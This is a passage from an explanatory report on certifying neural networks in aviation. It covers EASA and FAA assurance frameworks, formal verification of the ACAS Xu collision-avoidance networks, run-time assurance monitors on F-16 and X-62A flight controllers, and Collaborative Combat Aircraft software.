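Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from aircraft requirements to code and back up from small tests to tests of the whole aircraft. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), written with the company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped version developed in a joint project the year before. Developers first set requirements for the learned component, then prepare the data, plan the learning, train the network and verify the result. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft computer and verify it again. After an independent check of the data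 and learning, they return to testing the component and system against their requirements.

EASA also expects developers to put a limit on how much worse a network might do on new inputs than in testing. Here is a simple example. Suppose a tester marks each of n answers as acceptable or unacceptable and finds an error rate Ê. If the test pictures are independent and come from the same conditions as those in service, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate E satisfies

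E ≤ Ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For the 26,396 test pictures in the runway dataset and 95 percent confidence, the added margin is about 0.75 percentage points. If the network made no errors, a tighter formula would put the true error rate at no more than about one in 8,800 pictures. That would be useful for a function whose failure has minor effects, but it is far from sufficient for one whose failure would be catastrophic. Neither formula applies to a runway unlike the one in the pictures.

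Developers still have to work out many practical details. EASA has said that further research is needed to find workable ways of meeting its objectives. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, found no further guidance on how to define the operating conditions on which the whole process depends, and proposed tables for defining them.

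EASA's rules are not final. The agency proposed its first detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to publish its responses to comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept no learned components for critical functions (level A or B).

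### A joint standard, and the FAA's objection

Airlines fly the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, so manufacturers want one set of rules. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on a standard for learned components, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), an early product of this work, set out concerns about existing standards and what a new one would need.

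The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gives June 2026 as the committee's target for publication, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A or B.

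The draft uses a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the finished network too little. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the network and show that the installed system meets them. These characteristics include how closely the network's answers match the correct ones, how large its errors are likely to be on new inputs, and how much an answer changes when the input changes slightly. Developers must also show that their data cover the full range of valid inputs.

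The FAA's objection is a good one. Process records are strong evidence for conventional software partly because reviewers can read what each step produced. They can't read a network that way, and a team with perfect records may still train a bad one. A developer therefore needs to measure the finished network, but measurements cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Process evidence is also necessary because it is the best way to find out whether the data omitted night landings or whether developers had seen the test pictures.

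*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) combines them in a list of recommended evidence, compiled at NASA to inform the FAA and standards bodies. The list runs from the requirements and the choice of learning method to tests of the trained network, the converted network and the complete system. It also includes evidence that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate. It covers fixed networks trained on labelled examples. It does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger, whereas DO-178C does so for conventional software by setting different objectives for different levels.

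The FAA's roadmap has a similar scope. The agency plans to approve fixed networks before any that keep learning in service, begin with less critical functions, and use existing rules wherever they are adequate. An FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The two positions are compatible if the new standards replace only the existing steps that fail, as GE's combined approach does.

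### Whether a learned component can reach level A

The National Academies' doubts about learned components apply to the runway system. Its input filter has to recognise unfamiliar pictures, which is difficult with existing methods. If the training examples are in effect the specification, reviewers will find it hard to judge whether that specification is complete.

One reply is that the one-in-a-billion limit applies to the whole system, so the network doesn't have to meet it alone. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 flight hours, and a separate monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors, the system has one undetected error per billion flight hours. Engineers have long combined imperfect parts in this way. The calculation holds only if the monitor fails independently of the network, which is much more likely for a conventional monitor that uses different sensors than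 for a second network that processes similar images. The remaining difficulty is giving the monitor a safe action to take when it detects an error, which is easier at altitude than halfway down a runway.

Another response is to prove properties of a network mathematically instead of sampling its behaviour. Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, expects such formal methods to play a large role in bringing learned software onto aircraft. The runway network is small enough to make such a proof plausible. But a proof requires a precise statement of what the network should do, and defining mathematically which arrangements of 128 grey boxes count as a runway at night is difficult.

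Regulators could also start at level D and move up as they gain experience. That experience would teach them which evidence predicts good performance and which mistakes developers tend to make. It would not by itself supply the evidence for level A, because the limit for a catastrophic failure is a million times stricter than the limit for a minor one. Ten years of recommending cruising altitudes without trouble would be very little evidence that a different network can steer an aircraft after touchdown.

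## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: what mathematical proof can guarantee

An engineer can test a neural network on a million inputs without learning what it will do on the next one. If the network is small enough, a computer can sometimes prove that its output stays within limits for every input in a stated range. Researchers developed many of these proof methods on 45 small networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Those networks are a research prototype, and the published standard for ACAS Xu uses a table of numbers instead.

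### A table of decisions worked out in advance

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic is a long list of if-then rules, which can fail when someone acts in a way the rules do not cover. In 2002, TCAS told one of two aircraft converging over Überlingen, Germany, to climb and the other to descend. Both descended, the first on an air traffic controller's instructions and the second on TCAS's, and the aircraft collided. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse its advice to the second pilot.

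*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the successor, ACAS X. The three worked at Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, and the FAA formed a team of organisations to develop the system further. The engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules. They list the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each next situation, and the penalties. A near collision has a very large penalty, while an alert has a small one to discourage needless alerts.

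A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Suppose a near collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 1. One second earlier, flying straight on leads to a near collision with probability 0.3, and climbing with probability 0.05. The expected costs are 300 for flying on and 1 + 50 = 51 for climbing, so the computer records climbing as the best action and 51 as the cost of being in that situation. It uses that 51 when it works out the second before. In general, the expected cost Q of taking action a in situation s is

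Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of each next situation s′, and the minimum is over the next action a′. In flight, the system estimates its situation once a second and looks up the cheapest action.

ACAS Xu can order turns as well as climbs and descents, which makes up for the weaker climb of many drones, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Its table for turns has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

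The standards bodies RTCA (2020) in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published matching standards for ACAS Xu in December 2020. The algorithms in the European standard are in *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020). Deployment has been slower. A House bill, the *Next-Gen Collision Avoidance Act*, would give the FAA 180 days to send Congress a plan for bringing ACAS X, including Xu, into service.

### From the table to 45 networks

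The table for turns originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to about 2 gigabytes, or 600 million numbers, but even that was too large for older certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. They penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advisory scored best. The network needed 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They therefore replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each has about 11,000 adjustable numbers.

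In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 per 10,000, nearly equal to the table's 1.472, but an average can hide errors in the situations that matter most. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the widely used prototype networks with the tables point by point. The networks' advisories matched the tables' 92 to 99 percent of the time where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent of the time where they gave a turn. Some of this gap may come from version differences, because these tables have a different grid from the one Julian and colleagues describe.

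### A proof about two neurons

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Engineers call this function a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write it max(0, z). Here is a network with two of them. Its input x is the intruder's direction in degrees, negative to the left of the nose and positive to the right:

h₁ = max(0, x)
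h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 15 for every x from −10 to 10. The quickest check bounds each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 10, so y lies between 0 and 20. Because that upper bound is above 15, the check doesn't prove the requirement. It doesn't refute it either, because h₁ and h₂ can never both reach 10 for the same x.

The proof splits the range at zero. If x is between 0 and 10, h₂ is zero and y equals x, so y is at most 10. If x is between −10 and 0, h₁ is zero and y equals −x, so y is again at most 10. The requirement therefore holds for all infinitely many values in the range.

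Each ReLU can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A practical method has to rule out nearly all of them without examining each one.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to do this for the ACAS Xu networks. The program searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the required property. It starts by giving every neuron a trial value, then repairs contradictions with the network's equations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. Meanwhile it keeps tightening the bounds, which often shows that a neuron can be in only one state. After splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, the program could often settle the rest this way. If it rules out every case, no counterexample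 exists and the property holds.

They checked ten properties, each on between one and 45 networks.

| Property, simplified | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
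| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Distant intruder: "clear" (two properties) | 1 each | Proved | 56 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
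| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. Reluplex solved each of eight simpler problems in 93 seconds or less, while none of five general-purpose solvers solved more than three within four hours.

The 35 failures of one property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The other refutation exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

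### What the tools of 2025 and 2026 can handle

Verification tools have since become much faster. Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours per network on its first property, whereas the annual competition for such tools now sets a time limit of 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds much as in the two-neuron example, but with tighter formulas and on graphics processors that handle many cases at once. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem. It accepts most common kinds of network, including the transformers behind language models.

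The competition's problems include VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million adjustable numbers, roughly ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the properties checked on large image networks are usually much narrower than those checked on ACAS Xu. Typically, a tool checks whether tiny changes to a single picture can alter the network's answer, and the result does not cover other pictures.

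### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers therefore analyse the wrong network, because they bound the output of an ideal one, while the deployed network's output depends on the precision and order of its calculations.

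The verifier also rounds numbers in its calculations. Reluplex monitored its accumulated rounding error and recalculated when the error grew too large, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can make a verifier's result wrong. They found inputs that changed a network's answer, close to inputs around which the network had been verified as robust.

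Even the competition had trouble with rounding. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers began rerunning each counterexample in a fixed software environment, and a counterexample that only comes close to violating the specification no longer overturns another tool's proof.

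Developers can largely solve this problem for a small network on a known computer. One way is to prove a stricter bound than they need. In the two-neuron example, the output is at most 10 and the limit is 15, so a rounding error of a millionth cannot push it over the limit. When the margin is narrow, the verifier has to include the worst possible rounding error in its bounds, as Jia and Rinard recommend. Some tools also produce a proof that a separate program can check, which guards against mistakes in the verifier. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), one such tool, Marabou, can do this at reasonable speed for only some of the competition's problems, including ACAS Xu. Such a check still has to cover the arithmetic of the aircraft's own computer.

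### A correct advisory and a safe encounter

A more serious objection is that the Reluplex properties concern one advisory at a time. One property covers an approaching intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying almost head-on at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They close that distance in less than a second. The proof guarantees that the network will not advise "clear of conflict", but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, no turn can keep them apart.

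To show that the system prevents collisions, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the network gives another advisory based on the new situation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop under very favourable assumptions, with perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

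They worked backwards from every possible near collision, which they defined as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and with no vertical separation. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which divided the near collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this step until no earlier situation remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on. A path that reached that distance was a complete encounter ending in a near collision.

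The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters even without the rounding. In one, a faster intruder approached from behind while the drone was already moving away from its path, and the networks turned the drone back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the drone, so the angle jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. This was a tiny physical change but the largest possible change in the network's input.

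Random simulation is poor at finding such cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft also converged vertically, the average was 0.07, so an engineer would need more than 20 million encounters to expect one. Simulation measures average risk, and a system can lower that average while causing some collisions that would not have happened without it.

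Closed-loop analysis can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs avoided every near collision. The proof does not cover the original networks, but an aircraft could use the rounded version, which gives slightly cruder advice. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the method only has to run the network on each of them. If engineers do this on the aircraft's own computer, they also avoid any mismatch between ideal arithmetic and the arithmetic the computer performs.

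Because the assumptions are favourable, a failure is more conclusive than a success. A system that fails with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder is clearly not ready. If it succeeds, engineers still have to show that it copes with noisy measurements, slow responses and intruders that turn.

Another response is to keep the table's exact decisions. A "safety net" uses the network only where a check confirms that it agrees with the table, and stores the original entries everywhere else. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies how the network's design affects the combined size of the network and the stored entries. Boniol and colleagues replace the network with a decision diagram, built from the table, that merges identical branches. The diagram preserves every advisory and takes much less memory than the table, which weakens the case for the networks because their original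 purpose was to save memory. However, an exact copy would reproduce any unsafe advisories in the table, and Bak and Tran did not test the table.

### Writing down what a camera should see

ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify. Its inputs are a few numbers with plain meanings, and a table gives a reference answer for every point on a grid of input values. A network that detects people has no such reference, because nobody can write rules for recognising a person in an array of pixels.

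Researchers often prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one picture x and show that the network gives the same answer for every picture x′ in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount δ:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i

The proof is useful against faint noise or tampering. But if the network misses the person in the original picture, the proof guarantees that it will also miss the person in every other picture covered. If the person steps sideways, many pixels change by more than δ and the proof no longer applies.

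One approach is to describe the images indirectly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that defines its images through a generative model, a second network that produces images from a short list of numbers. If those numbers stood for a person's distance and the brightness of the light, a tool could try to prove that the detector works for every combination in a range. The proof would cover only images the generator can produce, so developers would also need evidence that real scenes resemble them. For example, the proof would not cover people under umbrellas if the generator never produced such images.

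A more practical reply is to divide the work between proof and flight trials. Engineers could prove that a drone avoids collisions as long as its camera estimates the intruder's distance to within 5 percent, and then measure in flight trials how often the camera is that accurate. The trials would give only a statistical answer, but the engineers would know from the proof how accurate the camera must be. To handle the remaining errors, they could add a monitor that takes over in flight.

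### What a proof adds to a safety argument

In an assurance case, a proof can cover every input in a region, while tests cover only a sample. Reviewers still need evidence that the property is the right one, that the region matches the operating conditions, and that the software on the aircraft is what the engineers verified. The Reluplex team's 35 refutations show why reviewers need evidence about the property, since even specialists wrote a requirement they later decided the system did not have to meet.

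A network in this role would need strong evidence behind it. The FAA rates a missing or incorrect advisory from the airliner version of ACAS X as hazardous, according to Maggard's presentation for the agency, *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). Software that could cause one without warning the crew must meet level B, the second strictest. The FAA allows a higher probability of failure than usual at that level because pilots also look out for traffic and controllers keep aircraft apart. A drone has nobody on board to look out, so the same allowance would be harder to justify. In Europe, EASA's initial refusal to accept learned components at level B would rule out such a network.

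Proof is especially useful after developers retrain a network, when their old test results no longer apply. The properties to be proved stay the same, so a computer can check them all again on the new network. With networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, developers could do this after every update and investigate the exact encounter in any counterexample before the new version flew.

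## Fighter jets with automatic recovery: limiting learned controllers in flight

A network that flies a fighter jet through a dogfight is much harder to specify than one that picks among five collision-avoidance advisories, so engineers are unlikely to prove that it always behaves well. They can instead use run-time assurance, which pairs the network with a simpler, trusted monitor that takes control when the aircraft nears a safety limit.

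The US Air Force has used automatic recovery since 2014 to keep F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. Learned controllers have since flown a modified F-16, and the Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets whose piloting software it expects to update often.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Hard turns can make a fighter pilot black out or lose track of which way is up. Pilots have also been so focused on a target that they flew into the ground. Engineers call crashing an undamaged aircraft in this way controlled flight into terrain, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* identifies it as the leading cause of F-16 pilot deaths.

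The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes over to keep an aircraft from crashing into the ground. The computer uses the aircraft's position and velocity and a digital terrain database to determine whether a collision is imminent (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it is, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up.

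To wait until the last safe moment, the computer needs to know how much height a recovery would take. Suppose an F-16 is flying at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive with its wings level. It is losing 100 metres of height every second, so a half-second delay before the pull-up takes effect costs 50 metres. In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce a force five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels about one of those five, and the other four bend the path into a circular arc of radius

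r = v² / 4g = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m

Before it levels out, the aircraft loses

r(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m

The total is 187 metres, so an F-16 in this dive has to start its recovery at least that far above the ground.

This calculation assumes constant speed, flat ground, no wind and a pull-up that reaches 5 g all at once. It also treats the effect of gravity as constant throughout the arc. That last approximation hardly matters, because letting the effect vary with the dive angle gives a total of 184 metres. Timing matters more, because each extra tenth of a second before the pull-up adds another ten metres to the height lost. An upside-down aircraft that needs two seconds to roll upright loses about 200 metres more.

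Speed and dive angle matter most. At 300 metres per second in a 60-degree dive, the same formula gives about 1,280 metres, or 4,200 feet. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over the Nevada test range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. In a fast, steep dive, those heights leave little margin. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

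The U.S. Air Force requires the system to prevent ground collisions but to activate only when necessary. These aims conflict because fighter pilots often fly low and pull out of dives late on purpose. If engineers added a 100-metre safety margin to the first example, the system would take over at 290 metres and interrupt a pilot who had planned to pull out at 250. Pilots who experience many such nuisance activations have good reason to want the system switched off, which would leave them without its protection. But with no margin, a small error in the terrain database could be fatal.

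The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The two organizations developed the system together, so neither is neutral, but a recovery that begins while the pilot is unconscious is persuasive evidence that the system works. The counts do not give a success rate because they leave out the times the system should have worked and did not.

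The laboratory attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain and says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of those. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths. Nearly all the rest come from hazards it was not built to handle. An automatic pull-up cannot restore lost power, for example. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that the jet, an F-16C, crashed in a field after partially losing power.

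### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to test experimental flight-control software. From 2022, the Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA used it to test "agents", programs that had learned air-combat manoeuvres through machine learning. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team flew the first agents in dogfights against a piloted F-16 less than a year after installing them. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

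Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent independently, but never had to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft were just over a second apart at their closest. Safety pilots could hardly notice a wrong turn, disengage the agent and steer away in that time, so the protection they provided depended on stepping in well before the closest approach, and on rules that kept the aircraft apart.

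Airman Magazine's *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development* reports that testers held the AI agents to the same training rules as human fighter pilots. The testers worked on these rules with the developers throughout testing and checked compliance again in the real aircraft. This is a sensible test, but an agent that has learned to follow a rule may still break it in an unfamiliar situation, so it is useful to have separate software enforce limits that don't depend on what the agent has learned.

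The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Such rapid change is useful in research, but it makes the flights weak evidence of reliability. Even 21 flawless flights with identical software would show only that reliability is at least 87 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. Because the software kept changing, that figure does not apply to the final version.

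The X-62A flights support the conclusion that a learned agent can fly close to another aircraft under test rules with a safety pilot aboard. This is narrower than the Air Force's claim that the programme proves machine learning can be used safely in flight-critical systems. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A left out: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air-to-air combat. An uncrewed jet in a war would have to deal with all of these without a safety pilot.

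### The Simplex design

Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, but the same arrangement can supervise any controller. Its general form is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which normally flies the aircraft and may be a neural network;
- a monitor, which checks whether the aircraft is nearing a safety limit;
- a trusted backup controller, which is simple enough to verify thoroughly;
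- a switch, which hands control to the backup when the monitor detects danger.

*Certified Control* (2021) explains that the monitor has to switch to the backup before the aircraft leaves the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep it safe. Engineers define this region inside a larger safe region, which contains every state that breaks no safety limit. In the dive example, the safe region is everywhere above the ground, while the recovery region starts about 190 metres up. An aircraft 100 metres up in that dive is still in the safe region, but a 5 g pull-up can't save it.

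A monitor and backup are useful for learned controllers because they don't require evidence about the network's inner workings. If they can prevent a ground collision whatever the network commands, they can still do so after developers retrain it. The evidence that they prevent collisions therefore remains valid after an update that would invalidate the network's own test results.

ASTM's standard F3269 sets out this approach for aircraft with functions too complex to certify by the usual methods. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) find the evidence that it works in aviation compelling, but they question whether it can get a learned component through civil certification. Even if the monitor, switch and backup meet civil aviation's level A, current practice requires the untrusted function to meet level C, whose traceability requirements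 are an obstacle for a neural network. The monitor must also detect every dangerous failure of that function under all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolating the monitor could meet the last requirement, but they are unsure whether the other two can be met.

Researchers disagree about how much to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the effort into verifying the monitor, switch and backup before flight. Another approach, used in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), has the computer check the backup's plan during flight, so even the backup can be a neural network. The aircraft always keeps a plan that the computer has already checked, and follows it if the computer cannot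 find a new safe one. In the paper's case study, groups of F-16s provably avoided collisions with one another even though the networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The program that predicts where each plan leads must still be trusted, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the aircraft.

### Blending instead of switching

A sudden switch to the backup can disrupt a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest safety margin h along the predicted path, then mixes the two commands:

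command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The pilot barely notices the software when the aircraft is far from any limit. The number β determines how early the software intervenes. If β is 0.01 per metre, the backup's share is 5 percent when the margin is 300 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres and 100 percent at zero.

In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. The pilot tried to fly through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them. In the g-force test, the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g. The software never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded with a slight lag. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, including this one.

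That small overshoot shows that the aircraft differs from the simplified model covered by the mathematical guarantee. The model treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points exactly along the flight path. Engineers can allow for the difference with a stricter limit, as they can for rounding errors, provided that they have measured how large the difference gets.

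The X-62A tests of this software used a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier applied a related safety filter to a neural network, but only in simulation. The network had learned by trial and error to fly a model of the X-62A, and the filter kept it within its limits once the researchers had tuned the settings. A pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits tests such software hard, but a network may issue combinations of commands that no pilot would try.

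### Sensors, fallbacks and hazards nobody listed

A monitor with bad measurements can cause a crash or fail to prevent one. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If an aircraft were flying through a mountain valley and its GPS position were off by half a kilometre, the computer would compare its path with the wrong slope. In wartime, an enemy may jam or falsify GPS signals.

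One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. A monitor that only has to measure height can use a basic radar altimeter, and its independence from the main system is worth more than better data. A monitor that needs a full picture of its surroundings should use the main system's sensors, since an objection cited by Fenn and colleagues, that those sensors will surely be better, is true in that case. Monitoring a network that interprets camera images is harder, because many monitors that detect unfamiliar images are learned components themselves, so engineers have to assure two networks.

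The backup maneuver must also take the aircraft somewhere safe. A pull-up works well for a working jet in open sky, but in a tight formation it could send the jet into another aircraft. The Air Force is working on a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. In combat, the level turn that kept the X-62A inside its test area might expose a jet to an approaching missile. The Predator that crashed near Nogales also had an automatic fallback, but it was designed for an aircraft with its engine running.

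Even with good sensors and a sound backup, a monitor guards only against the hazards that engineers have specified. A learned controller could stay within every limit on height, g-force and position while running out of fuel or chasing a friendly aircraft. Fenn and colleagues point out that engineers find it hard to specify a monitor for hazards they have not anticipated.

If a jet has a monitor for every known hazard, the monitors can issue conflicting commands. For example, one may command a climb to avoid a hill while another commands a descent to avoid an aircraft above. A further program then has to resolve the conflict, and with enough monitors and backups, that program may become as hard to assure as the learned controller. Run-time assurance is therefore most convincing for a few severe hazards with clear physical limits, such as hitting the ground. It is much less useful for judgments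 about targets or tactics.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2026

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two of them, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Six companies may compete to supply the piloting software, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

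Each aircraft has two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps it stable and handles the basic functions of flying. Mission autonomy, which the Air Force likens to the pilot in the seat, turns a human's broad instructions into manoeuvres and tactics. A government-owned standard defines how the two layers connect, so any approved mission software should work on any compliant aircraft. *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in February 2026 a prototype FQ-44 switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's in mid-flight.

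This separation is central to how the Air Force clears new software to fly. Its engineers concentrate airworthiness work on the flight layer, which changes less often than the mission layer. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) says the standard "minimizes airworthiness impacts" when developers add new capabilities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, developers can update the mission layer frequently without jeopardising the aircraft's basic safety.

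The mission layer then gets harder tasks in stages, as it proves itself on easier ones. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with the aircraft, compares it to a student pilot who must first show that they can fly, stay in their assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. Testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida follow a similar sequence with two XQ-58 drones that stand in for CCAs. Aerospace America reports that they started with navigation and safety checks, then tried intercepts with agents ranging from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning.

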